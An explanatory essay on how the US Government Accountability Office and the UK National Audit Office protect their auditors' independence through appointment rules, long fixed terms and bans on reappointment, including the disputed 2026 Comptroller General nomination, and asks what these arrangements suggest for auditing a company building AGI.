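# Legislative audit offices with long fixed terms, and what they suggest for auditing an AGI developer

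## What legislative audit offices are and whom they serve

A legislative audit office is a public body that examines how the executive spends money and conducts its business, and reports its findings to the legislature. Two long-established examples are the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the UK National Audit Office (NAO). The Comptroller General heads GAO. The British counterpart is the Comptroller and Auditor General, an officer of the House of Commons, and the NAO provides the staff and resources for this officer's audits. The Comptroller General serves a single fifteen-year term, and the Comptroller and Auditor General a single ten-year term. Neither can be dismissed by the president or prime minister alone.

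Few public officials hold their jobs on such terms. The reason for granting them to auditors lies in the way an audit works.

### The audited body, the auditor and the reader

The International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI) is the world association of national audit offices. According to its *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), any audit of public money involves at least three separate parties. The audited body, which INTOSAI calls the "responsible party", is the department, agency or company whose records and conduct the auditor examines. The auditor gathers evidence and compares it with criteria such as an accounting standard, a statute or a budget. The readers, whom INTOSAI calls the "intended users", rely on the resulting report and may be a legislature, an oversight board or the general public.

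A legislative audit is for the legislators who read it. A member of parliament who votes money for hospitals cannot go through the hospitals' ledgers, and the managers, who can, have an interest in how the ledgers look.

Suppose that a ministry pays contractors £500 million a year, and its auditor can find no invoices for £60 million of it. The head of the ministry chose this auditor, approves the fee, and can hire a different firm next year. Professional standards give the auditor several ways to report the gap. If the gap is not "material", meaning that knowing about it would be unlikely to influence a reader's decisions, the auditor can give a clean opinion. If it is material but confined to one part of the accounts, the auditor issues a "qualified" opinion, which accepts the accounts except for the missing part. If the possible effects are material and "pervasive", the auditor disclaims,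 telling the reader that no opinion is possible.

There is no formula for deciding whether £60 million is material or pervasive, and INTOSAI treats materiality as a matter of professional judgement. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to make these judgements in the ministry's favour, and can do so without writing anything false. Readers cannot tell whether a mild report describes a badly run ministry or a sound one. Professional pride and fear of later exposure discourage such leniency, but the auditor may never be exposed, whereas a harsher report is certain to displease the ministry immediately.

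A century ago, the US Congress worried about the same incentive as in the example, with the president in place of the head of the ministry. Until 1921 the president appointed the federal government's chief accounting officers, a Comptroller of the Treasury and six auditors. The House Select Committee on the Budget's *National Budget System* (1921) argued that these men could not expect to keep their posts if they criticised waste or inefficiency in the departments. It added that they made no such criticisms, though every department gave them occasion to. James Good, the congressman who chaired the committee, had warned in an earlier debate that without strong safeguards the new auditors, like the old ones, would "dare not criticize an executive official" (quoted from the congressional record in Trask's *GAO History 1921-1991*, 1991). Good and the committee were arguing for a bill, and they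 described the auditors' motives without measuring how much waste had gone unreported.

Both countries' remedy was to make the auditor depend on an outside body for job security, money and an audience. An outside body is an institution, separate from the audited body, that appoints, pays or protects the auditor, or receives the reports. For GAO and the NAO, that institution is mainly the legislature, so the auditor is still dependent, but mostly no longer on the body it audits.

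### How the two offices arose

Britain's office dates from 1866, when the Exchequer and Audit Departments Act merged two older offices, the Comptroller of the Exchequer and the Commissioners for Audit, into a single Comptroller and Auditor General. The Act also required every department to produce annual accounts, which gave the Public Accounts Committee of the House of Commons material to examine. William Gladstone had set up the committee in 1861, when he was Chancellor of the Exchequer.

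The Comptroller and Auditor General had two jobs, as the title suggests. As comptroller, he authorised the Bank of England to release money to the government, after checking that the sum was within the amount Parliament had voted. As auditor, he examined the departments' accounts and reported on them to Parliament. The National Audit Office's own history describes the result as a cycle in which the Commons authorises spending, the Comptroller and Auditor General does these two jobs, and the Committee considers the findings. From the 1870s the Committee took evidence in person from senior officials, normally the heads of departments. At first the auditor's staff had to examine every transaction. This became unrealistic as government grew, especially during the First World War, and an Act of 1921 let them test a sample and rely in part on the departments' own controls.

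By the 1960s critics in Parliament and the universities saw two weaknesses. The auditor had no specific power to report on whether lawful spending had also been good value, and the safeguards against government influence seemed inadequate because, under the 1866 arrangements, the supporting staff came from the civil service. The National Audit Act 1983, which began as a private member's bill with all-party support, addressed both. It made the Comptroller and Auditor General an officer of the House of Commons, with an express power to report at his own discretion on the economy, efficiency and effectiveness of spending. It replaced the old department with the NAO, whose staff the auditor appointed. It also created the Public Accounts Commission, a committee of MPs that agrees the NAO's budget and oversees its running. The Commission is separate from the Public Accounts Committee, which holds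 hearings on the auditor's reports.

The second rebuilding came in 2011, after a review the Commission had started in 2007. The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 Explanatory Notes* (2011) describe a new corporate body whose board has a non-executive chair and a non-executive majority. The Comptroller and Auditor General became its chief executive but not its employee, and a ten-year limit replaced an unlimited term. The board sets strategy and monitors how the auditor does the job, but the auditor keeps "complete discretion" over the audit functions. Gareth Davies has held the post since June 2019.

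In the United States, the auditors began inside the executive branch. The first Congress put a comptroller and an auditor in the Treasury Department in 1789. The comptroller's role was to be an independent watchdog, but the principal accounting officers still worked under the Secretary of the Treasury in 1920. The debts of the First World War gave reformers a chance to change this. President Woodrow Wilson vetoed a first bill in 1920 because of its clause on removing the Comptroller General, and President Warren Harding signed a revised version on 10 June 1921.

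Under the *Budget and Accounting Act, 1921*, the US Congress created a General Accounting Office "independent of the executive departments". The office took over the powers and staff of the Treasury's comptroller and auditors and, as Trask notes, their furniture. The first Comptroller General, John McCarl, started work with 1,708 employees.

That founding phrase specifies which institutions GAO is independent of, but not which branch of government it belongs to, and Trask points out that nothing in the 1921 Act expressly placed it in the legislative branch. Members of Congress thought of the Comptroller General's work as partly judicial and wanted to protect the officeholder as they would a judge. The phrase survives in the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, while GAO's *U.S. Comptroller General* now describes the office as an agency within the legislative branch. Congress changed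 GAO's name to the Government Accountability Office in 2004. An acting head has run it since the last Comptroller General's term ended in December 2025. Heckman (2026), in *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*, reported on 1 December 2026 that a nominee, Eric Ueland, had cleared committee but not the full Senate.

### What the offices do, and what they cannot do

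INTOSAI sorts public audits into three main types. A financial audit tests whether a body's accounts are free from material misstatement due to fraud or error. A compliance audit tests whether spending and other activities followed the relevant laws and rules. A performance audit, which the British call a value-for-money study, examines whether a programme is economical, efficient and effective, and what might improve it.

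Auditors have more freedom in a performance audit than in a financial audit. In a financial audit, the department presents its figures and the auditor tests them. In a performance audit, the department normally presents no such statement, so the auditor chooses the subject and the criteria and does the measuring. This makes performance audits more useful to a legislature that wants to know why a programme failed, but it also creates more decisions that an audited body might try to influence.

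According to the National Audit Office's *Governance of the NAO*, Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General certifies the accounts of all government departments and many other public bodies, and reports to Parliament on whether they have used their resources efficiently and effectively.

GAO took up performance work gradually. Until the end of the Second World War it mainly checked the legality and adequacy of federal spending, voucher by voucher. As federal programmes grew, it turned to helping Congress monitor them. In 1974 Congress widened GAO's role in evaluation and in the budget process. According to GAO's *History*, it then began to recruit scientists, actuaries and specialists in fields such as health care. Today it does most of its work at the request of congressional committees or because a law or committee report requires it.

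GAO has also done legal work since it was founded. In 1926 McCarl described its principal function as deciding whether particular spending or collection of money was lawful, and in fiscal year 1930 his 29 attorneys and their assistants prepared 5,148 decisions. GAO still issues legal opinions on the use of federal funds. It also rules on protests over government contracts and reviews presidential proposals to cancel or delay spending. Those reviews draw it into disputes over impoundment, the executive's withholding of money that Congress has appropriated, where a GAO opinion can amount to a finding that the administration has broken the law.

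Even so, neither office can order the executive to act. The Comptroller General cannot close a wasteful programme, and the Comptroller and Auditor General cannot impose new controls on a ministry whose existing ones are inadequate. Both offices began with some stronger powers over money. The British auditor controlled the release of public money, and under the 1921 Act the account balances that the Comptroller General certified were "final and conclusive" for the executive branch. But those powers concern whether a payment is lawful and how an account stands. The auditor can only investigate, report and make recommendations on how a department is run. Some other countries made their audit office a court, whose judges can issue binding decisions against officials who handle public money.

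### The international standard

INTOSAI set out what such offices need in the Lima Declaration of 1977 and the Mexico Declaration of 2007, printed together in its *Declarations of Lima and Mexico* (2013). The Lima Declaration says that an audit office can work objectively and effectively only if it is independent of the audited body and protected against outside influence. It acknowledges that this independence cannot be absolute, since every state institution is part of the state. It also leaves the government solely responsible for its own acts; ministers are not subordinate to the auditor and cannot absolve themselves by citing the auditor's findings. The Mexico Declaration sets out eight principles of independence, including "sufficiently long and fixed terms" for the head of the office, and adds that the legislature, too, should not direct the choice or conduct of audits. In 2011 the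 UN General Assembly encouraged its members to apply both declarations. They remain ideals, and the Mexico Declaration acknowledges that no audit office met every provision at the time.

### Six parts of the protection

"Independence" is too broad a term for comparing real offices, because an auditor can be secure in one respect and exposed in another. It can be divided into six protections, each against a particular way of putting pressure on an auditor.

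| Part | What an audited body could do if it controlled this part | Principle in the Mexico Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Choose a friendly or timid auditor | 2 |
| Term | Offer reappointment as a reward, or wait for a short term to run out | 2 |
| Removal | Dismiss the auditor after an unwelcome finding | 2 |
| Resources | Cut the money and staff that a thorough audit needs | 8 |
| Access | Keep back the records that matter | 4 |
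| What follows a report | Delay the report, suppress it or ignore it | 5, 6 and 7 |

The two remaining principles, a clear basis in law and a broad mandate, support all six. Strength in one part does not make up for weakness in another. A Comptroller General whom nobody can dismiss still learns little if a department withholds its files, and full access to those files achieves little if nobody acts on the report.

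Legislative audit developed around government departments. An AGI developer is a company or state project building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people do. It presents the same three-party problem, since governments, customers and the public cannot inspect its records and conduct and would have to rely on somebody's report. Legislative audit offices ordinarily audit public spending, so a state project would fit their work better than a private company would. The Lima Declaration extends public audit to commercial enterprises in which the government has a substantial stake or a dominating influence, and to bodies that receive public subsidies. A developer funded by investors and its own sales is neither, and no legislature votes its budget or expects accounts in return.

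An AGI developer's auditor would therefore need an outside body like the ones GAO and the NAO already had. Could a tie to an institution that the developer does not control give the auditor each part of the protection those offices have, and which institution could that be?

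## How the auditor is chosen

In the United States, the president nominates the head of GAO, which audits the president's own departments. Congress has never taken that power away, but in 1980 it created a commission of its own leaders to recommend candidates. At the next three vacancies, presidents nominated people whom commission members had recommended. In 2026 the commission never met. In Britain, the prime minister also proposes the auditor, but only with the consent of an MP who is normally from the opposition.

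### The American procedure

When the top position at GAO becomes vacant, section 703 of title 31 of the U.S. Code establishes a commission of ten members of Congress. They are the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate (by custom the majority party's longest-serving senator), the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the chair and senior minority member of one oversight committee in each chamber. The commission must recommend at least three people, and the president may ask for more names. The president then nominates someone, and the Senate confirms or rejects the nominee by simple majority.

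Half of the commission's members come from the House, which has no other part in the choice because only the Senate votes on confirmation.

The membership list also determines the party balance. A party that controls both chambers holds six of the ten seats, and if control is split, each party holds five. Section 703 contains no voting rule, so six members of one party could send the president three names that the other four oppose. It also doesn't set a date for the first meeting or assign anyone to call it.

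The law also does not expressly require the president to choose from the commission's list. The 1980 Act had the commission submit names "to the President for consideration", but drafters rewording the law in 1982 dropped that phrase as surplus. Gene Dodaro, the last permanent Comptroller General, addressed this gap in *To appoint the next comptroller general of the United States* (2026), written with his predecessor David Walker and the economist Steve Hanke. They quote the Senate report on the 1980 bill, under which the president could look elsewhere "in his discretion" but should give the commission's recommendations "great weight". They argue that a president cannot weigh a list that does not exist, and that the Act already lets a president who dislikes the names ask for more.

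This is a convincing account of what Congress wanted in 1980, but it is less clear what happens when the commission does nothing. The ten members must recommend candidates, but section 703 sets no consequence if they don't. Congress may not have been free to go much further, because the Constitution gives the president the power to nominate senior federal officers, and a law limiting him to three names would have invited a legal challenge.

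### Three searches, 1981 to 2010

The procedure ran smoothly in 1981. Krawzak (2026), in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*, recounts that the Democratic Speaker, Tip O'Neill, and the Republican Senate majority leader, Howard Baker, wrote jointly to President Ronald Reagan to say that the commission had voted to recommend eight candidates. Reagan picked Charles Bowsher from the eight, and the Senate confirmed him.

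Bowsher's term ended in 1996, when Bill Clinton was president and Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. The commission took a while to form, then interviewed several candidates and deliberated for months without agreeing. Its Republicans and Democrats eventually sent Clinton separate lists, and he had a third of his own. David Walker was on all three, and the Senate confirmed him more than two years after Bowsher left.

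Walker resigned in March 2008, before his term ended. This time the commission set up a website with application instructions and questions for candidates, and it interviewed about 20 people over the next two years. It split again, with the Democratic majority sending President Barack Obama its list in 2010 and the Republicans following with theirs. Obama nominated Dodaro, who had been GAO's acting head since Walker left, and the Senate confirmed him unanimously.

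All three searches made this way produced a nominee whom both parties could accept, which was the commission's purpose. But two of them ended in rival lists, and each of those left GAO without a permanent head for more than two years. Dodaro and his co-authors write that the method "has worked like a charm", which is generous given this record, and two of the three writers got the job through it.

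Of the three commissions, only the one with five members from each party agreed on a single list. Three cases are too few to prove anything, but the pattern makes sense. Neither party can approve a list alone when the seats are evenly split, whereas a majority of six to four has little need to compromise, and the minority loses nothing by writing its own list. When the commission produces separate lists, a consensus nominee depends on the president wanting one, as Clinton did when he looked for the name that appeared on every list, though he was not legally required to.

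### The 2026 nomination

Dodaro's term ended on 30 December 2025. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, and the commission did not meet for more than ten months. The elections of November 2026 gave Democrats control of Congress from January, so Republicans had about seven weeks left to confirm a nominee without Democratic votes.

On the afternoon of Wednesday 11 November, a federal holiday, Republican staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee asked some Democratic offices to suggest candidates for Comptroller General by 8 a.m. the next day. The previous commission had spent more than a year on its search, according to *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader* (Heckman, 2026). On Thursday the committee's chairman, Rand Paul, gave notice of a hearing a week later for more than a dozen nominees. The notice named all of them except one,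 listed only as "a nominee to be Comptroller General".

The White House seems to have made its choice already. According to *Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland’s Nomination as GAO Head* (2026), a letter from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), GAO had reportedly received ethics paperwork for Ueland before the commission's members could put forward anyone else.

On 16 November, President Donald Trump nominated Ueland to head GAO. Ueland is deputy director for management at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. GAO has repeatedly found that OMB illegally withheld appropriated money, and OMB's director, Russell Vought, has said that GAO should not exist. *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) describes Ueland's long career in both Congress and the White House. He was chief of staff to Bill Frist, a Republican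 Senate majority leader, and ran the Republican staff of the Senate Budget Committee for four years. He later directed legislative affairs in the White House during Trump's first term. The Senate confirmed him to his OMB post by 52 votes to 45, on party lines.

The hearing on 19 November lasted about an hour and covered 13 nominees. Ueland told the senators that he would not be "a stooge" or "a lackey". He also said that he was not there "as a plant" and had hardly discussed the job with Vought, as Heckman and Newhouse (2026) reported in *‘I’m not here as a plant.’* Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, had sent him GAO's decisions on impoundment beforehand. Ueland acknowledged that he had not reviewed them, saying he did not want to "prejudge" them and had not been involved in "many" of the matters they dealt with. A few Republicans outside the committee had already publicly expressed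 doubts about him. The committee's own Republicans did not raise them, according to Talking Points Memo's *Senate Dems Slam GOP & GAO Nom* (2026).

Senator John Curtis of Utah had worried that Ueland was too partisan a choice, but within a week he announced that he would vote yes, having received "clear commitments" on GAO's independence. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is retiring, opposed Ueland because he could not imagine him withstanding pressure from "the people that put him there". Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (2026) quotes both men.

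On 1 December the committee approved the nomination by 8 votes to 7, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against (FedScoop, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*, 2026).

The full Senate has not voted. Republican leaders planned to confirm a large batch of nominees before the end of the year in a single vote, with no option to reject individual nominees. Tillis refused to let Ueland into the batch. The majority can still bring up the nomination separately, but doing so would use some of the little floor time left in December and would make each Republican vote on Ueland individually. On 4 December Tillis was still refusing and Ueland was out of the batch, according to Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026), which summarised reports from Semafor and Roll Call.

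This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any nomination still pending on that date goes back to the president. If that happens, Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who takes over the committee in January, plans to look for someone both parties can support.

### For and against Ueland

Paul defended the process by saying that Democrats had "known about this for months and months and months" and that in 2010 each party had simply submitted its own list. "They just need to make their list and submit it," he told reporters. The 2010 search did end that way, but those two lists came out of some 20 interviews, while Democratic offices in 2026 had one night to make theirs. His point about the months of inaction is stronger, because the legal duty to act fell on all ten commissioners, and four of them were Democrats. But Republicans held the other six seats and could have met at any time to recommend Ueland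 along with two others, and they did not.

At the committee vote, Paul also argued that waste and fraud had got worse while Dodaro ran GAO. He blamed Congress for not acting on GAO's recommendations, so his argument gives no reason to want a different kind of auditor.

Supporters can make a stronger case from Ueland's years on Senate staff, which taught him what Congress needs from an auditor. They also have a partial precedent in Elmer Staats, who led GAO from 1966 to 1981 and came straight from the post of deputy director at the Bureau of the Budget, OMB's predecessor. Krawzak calls it unprecedented for a top OMB official to be put forward for GAO, which is true only of OMB under its present name. Coming from the budget office need not make someone a bad auditor. However, Staats had served in the bureau under presidents of both parties, and the Senate confirmed him with broad support from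 both parties.

Critics make two objections, which would have different remedies. The first is about the process. Dodaro and his co-authors quote Henry Wray, a former GAO attorney who helped develop the 1980 law, as finding that the nomination "violates both the letter and the spirit of the law". Tillis now opposes the nomination mainly on this ground. Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026) carries a HuffPost report in which he insisted that he objected to the White House bypassing Congress, not to Ueland himself. A proper search would answer this objection, even if it produced the same nominee.

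The other part is about Ueland's current job, and a better process would not fix it. As POGO puts it, he would go from leading an agency that made disputed decisions to leading the agency that judges whether they were lawful. Auditors call this a self-review threat. People asked to assess their own past decisions tend to find them sound. Ueland could recuse himself from cases he had worked on, but he would still have to judge OMB's new decisions, made by his former colleagues under the president who nominated him. Peters complained that at the hearing Ueland "just parroted the president's opposition" to the Impoundment Control Act, the 1974 law that restricts impoundment and that the Comptroller General helps enforce.

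In an open letter to the committee, 540 former GAO employees wrote that GAO gives both parties a common set of facts to argue from, and that if one party regards its head as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss". On this view, Democrats would discount a report that cleared the administration even if Ueland ran GAO impeccably. A unanimous confirmation protects against that in a way a party-line vote cannot, even if the nominee later proves fair. The same reasoning would apply to a partisan Democrat.

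Ueland's assurances are hard to assess, because any nominee would give them. Curtis promised to use "any oversight authority necessary to ensure he keeps his word", but senators would have less power over Ueland than over almost any other appointee. Section 703 allows Congress to remove a Comptroller General only by impeachment, or by joint resolution for a short list of causes such as neglect of duty, and a broken assurance is not obviously one of them. Ueland would also have no need to please the president, though, because the president could not dismiss him, and his term would run to 2041, more than a decade after this administration ends. Perhaps he would surprise his critics, as some judges have surprised the presidents who chose them, but senators would have to confirm him for fifteen years without knowing whether he would.

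### Who runs GAO in the meantime

Orice Williams Brown has led GAO as acting Comptroller General since Dodaro left. Section 703 puts a Deputy Comptroller General in charge during a vacancy. If that post is empty too, the job goes to a GAO officer or employee whom the outgoing Comptroller General has designated. Walker chose Dodaro this way in 2008. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 lets a president name temporary heads for many executive agencies, but it expressly excludes GAO.

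This matters because GAO has spent a good deal of time without a permanent head. The gap between Bowsher and Walker lasted about 25 months, from autumn 1996 to autumn 1998, and the gap between Walker and Dodaro lasted about 33, from March 2008 to December 2010. The present gap has passed 11 months. In total, acting heads without presidential nomination or Senate confirmation have run the office for about 69 of the 362 months since Bowsher left, or 19 per cent.

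That is a fairly safe default for an auditor's independence. If a president leaves the post empty, it is filled by a senior GAO official whom the last Comptroller General trusted, rather than by a friend of the president. GAO has also continued to publish critical findings under Brown. In November 2026 it reported that the Department of Homeland Security had paid up to five times the property value for a warehouse near Detroit that proved unsuitable as a detention centre.

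The arrangement has weak points. An acting head who wants the permanent job, as Dodaro presumably did, has a reason not to annoy the president who nominates or the senators who confirm. The removal clause of section 703 mentions the Comptroller General and the deputy but not an acting head, so it is unclear how far Brown shares their protection. The section also does not cover what happens if an acting head leaves before the vacancy is filled.

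### The British procedure

The monarch appoints Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General at the formal request of the House of Commons, known as an address. Under the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011, which kept a rule from 1983, only the prime minister may propose the motion for this address, and only with the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee. The Commons then votes on the motion, and the House of Lords has no part in the process.

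A government normally has a majority in the Commons and can expect to win the vote, so the main check is the earlier step in which the prime minister needs the chair's agreement. By long practice the chair is an opposition MP. Since 2010 the whole House has elected the chair by secret ballot, which makes it harder for party managers to put a compliant colleague there. When Gareth Davies took office in June 2019, the prime minister, Theresa May, was a Conservative and the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was Labour, so neither party could have appointed him alone.

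If the parties cannot agree in Britain, neither the prime minister nor the chair can put a motion until they find a candidate both accept. A government that wanted to appoint someone without the chair's agreement would first have to change the Act, in public. In the United States, a divided commission sends two lists or none, and the president can still nominate whomever he likes. A bare majority of the Senate can then confirm that person without any votes from the other party. If the British rule had applied in Washington in 2026, Trump would have needed the agreement of someone in Peters's position to nominate anyone.

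British law gives one person a veto over the appointment, and by custom that person comes from the opposition. American law gives the minority four seats on a commission but no veto. Everything beyond that was custom, which lasted as long as presidents and Senate leaders chose to follow it.

The British rule also has drawbacks. It depends heavily on a single MP, who might be careless or want to avoid conflict. The 2011 Act does not require the chair to come from the opposition, so a Commons majority that abandoned that practice could give the veto to a member of the prime minister's own party. Because the bargaining takes place before the motion, MPs see only one name and never learn who else was considered. The American commissions of the 1990s and 2000s were slow, but they reviewed a wide range of candidates.

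### Should Congress appoint alone?

If the problem is that the audited body picks its auditor, the simplest remedy is to take the choice away from the president. Congress already does this for some of its other agencies. The Speaker and the president pro tempore appoint the director of the Congressional Budget Office. Since the law changed in 2023, a commission of congressional leaders has appointed the Architect of the Capitol, who maintains the Capitol's buildings.

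The Comptroller General's powers make the same step harder for GAO. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that officials appointed by Congress may investigate and inform, as a congressional committee might, but may not enforce the law, including by filing enforcement suits. Most of GAO's work is investigating and informing, and could continue if Congress made the appointment. GAO would probably lose the power to sue the administration for the release of impounded money. The constitutionality of that power is already disputed, and appointment by Congress would weaken the case for it further. The power matters in the current debate about GAO. Raw Story reports that one of Tillis's worries is that Ueland would be the only official able to take OMB to court on Congress's behalf.

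A more practical objection is that taking away the president's role changes very little when one party controls both the presidency and Congress, though it protects the auditor when different parties control them. In November 2026 the president's party controlled both chambers. Its senators set up the hearing before anyone had announced a nominee, and its members carried the committee vote. A Congress that appointed by simple majority could have given Ueland the job without the president's help.

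A rule requiring the minority's agreement would have made a difference, whoever does the appointing. Britain has such a rule. The Senate could adopt a similar one, for example by refusing to consider any nominee for Comptroller General recommended by fewer than seven of the ten commissioners. Seven votes would require at least one member of the minority when the commission divides six to four, and at least two from each party when it divides evenly. This would be compatible with *Buckley*, because the president would keep his constitutional power to nominate and the Senate is always free to withhold its consent. A determined majority could still set the rule aside, as Senate majorities did with the filibuster of nominees in 2013 and 2017, but it would have to do so openly and for a single appointment.

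Such a rule would lengthen vacancies, which are already long. Longer vacancies would do less harm at GAO than at most agencies, because the last Comptroller General chose the person who runs the office during a deadlock.

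## Length of term, pay and later employment

Both auditors serve a single long term, which protects their independence in two ways. The length of the term lets an auditor outlast most of the politicians whose spending the office examines. The ban on reappointment means the auditor can't win a second term by pleasing them. A country can adopt either rule without the other.

### A long term or a ban on its own

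The Auditor-General of Seychelles serves a fairly long term of seven years and is then "eligible for reappointment", according to the *Constitution of the Republic of Seychelles* (2010). An auditor on these terms has little to fear in the first few years from annoying the people who will decide on renewal, but by the sixth year a harsh report could lead them to deny the auditor another seven-year term.

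Britain considered this problem when it rewrote its rules. John Tiner, a former chief executive of the country's financial regulator, told the Public Accounts Commission in his *Review of the National Audit Office's Corporate Governance* (2008) that seeking reappointment might compromise an auditor's judgements "either in reality or perception" as the renewal date approached.

An auditor who instead served two years and could never return would have no renewal to hope for, but every president would choose at least one auditor, and a department with something to hide could stall until the current one left. The auditor would also need another job almost at once, and the audited bodies are obvious employers. Two years is also very little time to learn the work. Tiner thought even five years was too short for a job this complex.

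The ban also has to cover a later return, or an auditor could leave, wait and hope for a second appointment. In its *Inquiry into 2016 Strategic Review of the ACT Auditor-General*, a committee of the Australian Capital Territory's Legislative Assembly recommended bringing back a single seven-year term and ruling out reappointment at any time afterwards.

### The arithmetic of rare appointments

If every Comptroller General served exactly fifteen years and the successor started the next day, there would be one appointment every fifteen years. A four-year presidency that could fall anywhere in that cycle would have a 4/15 chance (about 27 per cent) of including an appointment, and an eight-year presidency would have an 8/15 chance (about 53 per cent).

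In practice, a new Comptroller General took office in seven of the 26 four-year presidential terms between 1921 and 2025, which is also 27 per cent. The match is partly luck, because early departures by several Comptrollers General made appointments more frequent and long vacancies made them less frequent.

A president's chance of choosing an auditor matters less than how long the president then works under that auditor. An appointment made during a four-year presidency comes halfway through on average, leaving two years. Multiplying those two years by the 4/15 chance of making an appointment gives about half a year, so four-year presidents would spend an average of 13 per cent of their time under an auditor they had appointed. For eight-year presidents the figure is 27 per cent. In general, if a presidency lasts *L* years and the auditor's term lasts *T* years, with *T* at least as long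 as *L*, the chance of making an appointment is *L/T* and the average share of time under one's own appointee is *L/2T*. If Comptrollers General served only five years, a four-year president would have an 80 per cent chance of appointing one and would on average spend 40 per cent of the presidency under their own appointee.

Britain's auditor serves a ten-year term, so a government that lasts five years has a 50 per cent chance of facing an appointment. On average, such governments would spend 25 per cent of their time under an auditor appointed while they were in office.

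However, a longer term does not reduce a president's total influence over the office. With fifteen-year terms, a president who serves four years has a 4/15 chance of appointing an auditor for fifteen years, an average of four years of auditing. With five-year terms, the chance is 4/5 and the average is still four years. But with the longer term, most of those years fall after the president has left office, when the auditor is examining somebody else's spending.

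A long term also makes a bad appointment last longer. Suppose that one appointment in eight turns out badly. On average, the office has a bad head for an eighth of the time, whether terms last five years or fifteen. But with fifteen-year terms, the bad spells are three times as long and come a third as often. One long spell is probably worse than three short ones, because good staff leave and legislators get used to ignoring the reports. The initial choice is therefore more important with long terms, which is why a disputed nomination like the one in 2026 matters so much.

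All of this depends on the audited leaders leaving office on a timetable. A company's founder doesn't have to, and one who controls the company could stay for thirty years, through two auditors' fifteen-year terms. A long term would not reliably outlast such a founder, but a ban on reappointment would still work.

### How long Comptrollers General have served

The table below leaves out time as acting head. *US Comptrollers General to date as of Jan 2011* (2011), compiled by GAO's staff union, gives the dates up to Dodaro's appointment.

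| Comptroller General | In office | Years served | Completed the term? | Years under the appointing president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John McCarl | 1921–1936 | 15.0 | Yes | 2.1 |
| Fred Brown | 1939–1940 | 1.2 | No | 1.2 |
| Lindsay Warren | 1940–1954 | 13.5 | No | 4.4 |
| Joseph Campbell | 1954–1965 | 10.6 | No | 6.1 |
| Elmer Staats | 1966–1981 | 15.0 | Yes | 2.9 |
| Charles Bowsher | 1981–1996 | 15.0 | Yes | 7.3 |
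| David Walker | 1998–2008 | 9.3 | No | 2.2 |
| Gene Dodaro | 2010–2025 | 15.0 | Yes | 6.1 |

Four of the eight completed the term, and the average stay was just under twelve years. Together the eight served about 95 years, but the president who had appointed them was still in office for only about 32 of those years.

Brown and Warren left because of poor health, according to GAO's *Our 3rd Comptroller General Lindsay C. Warren* (2016). Campbell retired, and Walker resigned to run a new foundation.

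The law sets a maximum term but lets an auditor leave early, so an auditor can influence who picks the successor. Critics often accuse Supreme Court justices of timing their retirements in this way. There is no sign of it in GAO's record. Warren, Campbell and Walker were each appointed by a president of one party and left under a president of the other. Campbell, appointed by Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, retired in 1965, which let Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, choose Staats. If Campbell had completed his term, Richard Nixon, a Republican, would have made the choice.

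Each new Comptroller General gets a full fifteen years from the day of taking office, so an early exit or a slow replacement shifts the date of every later appointment. Eisenhower took more than seven months to nominate Campbell, according to GAO's *Our 4th Comptroller General, Joseph Campbell* (2019). Congress could prevent this by fixing the dates of each term and having a replacement serve only the rest of the term, as it does for governors of the Federal Reserve. But the replacement might then serve only a year or two, which has the drawbacks of any short term.

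Until 1988, the law also shortened some terms by requiring a Comptroller General to retire at 70. Congress then made retirement at that age optional for those with at least ten years' service. Under the old rule, Dodaro, who was born in 1951, would have had to leave in 2021.

### Why Britain ended unlimited tenure

Before 2011, Britain's auditor had an unlimited term. This gave both protections in their strongest form, because the auditor could outlast any government and never needed reappointment. Parliament ended the unlimited term after a dispute over one auditor's expenses.

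Sir John Bourn became Comptroller and Auditor General in 1988. In 2007 the magazine *Private Eye* obtained his travel records through a freedom of information request. He had made 43 foreign trips in three years, 22 of them with his wife, at a cost of £336,000, according to *Watchdog cleared over travel bill*, a BBC report archived by News Sniffer. The NAO replied that the trips were official business and part of its international work.

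The Independent later reported that Bourn had dined with contacts 164 times between 2004 and April 2007, at an average cost of £154. He had also attended the British Grand Prix as a guest of the arms manufacturer BAE, and a polo event as a guest of EDS, which supplied the government with computer systems. The hospitality raises a more serious question about independence than the flights do, because BAE and EDS both sold to the departments he audited.

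The Public Accounts Commission found that Bourn had acted "in accordance with the existing rules". That was limited reassurance, since the 1983 Act had given him complete discretion over how the NAO was run. In July 2007 the Commission told the auditor to follow the expenses rules for the most senior civil servants. It had the chair of the NAO's audit committee check his planned spending, and required a report on his actual spending every six months.

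In October Downing Street announced that Bourn would retire at the end of January 2008. Accountancy Age's *Bourn retirement splits MP opinion* quotes Norman Baker, a Liberal Democrat who had called for Bourn to go, as saying that Bourn had made the correct decision. Austin Mitchell, a longstanding member of the Public Accounts Committee, thought the expenses deserved criticism but not resignation. He blamed the lack of a proper system of governance, which he thought had made such an affair likely to happen sooner or later.

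Tiner's review began the same month. It covered the NAO's governance, not Bourn's expenses, but the two were plainly connected. Heald wrote in *A reform too far* that none of the reform would have happened without the media criticism of Bourn.

Tiner recommended a single term of eight years. He wanted it long enough for the auditor to become an effective leader, but short enough that the office would not become too closely identified with one personality. He also thought that an occasional change of leader helps an organisation improve. The Commission agreed but preferred ten years, to give the auditor more time to gain experience. These arguments are about running an organisation well, and none implies that long tenure makes an auditor lenient.

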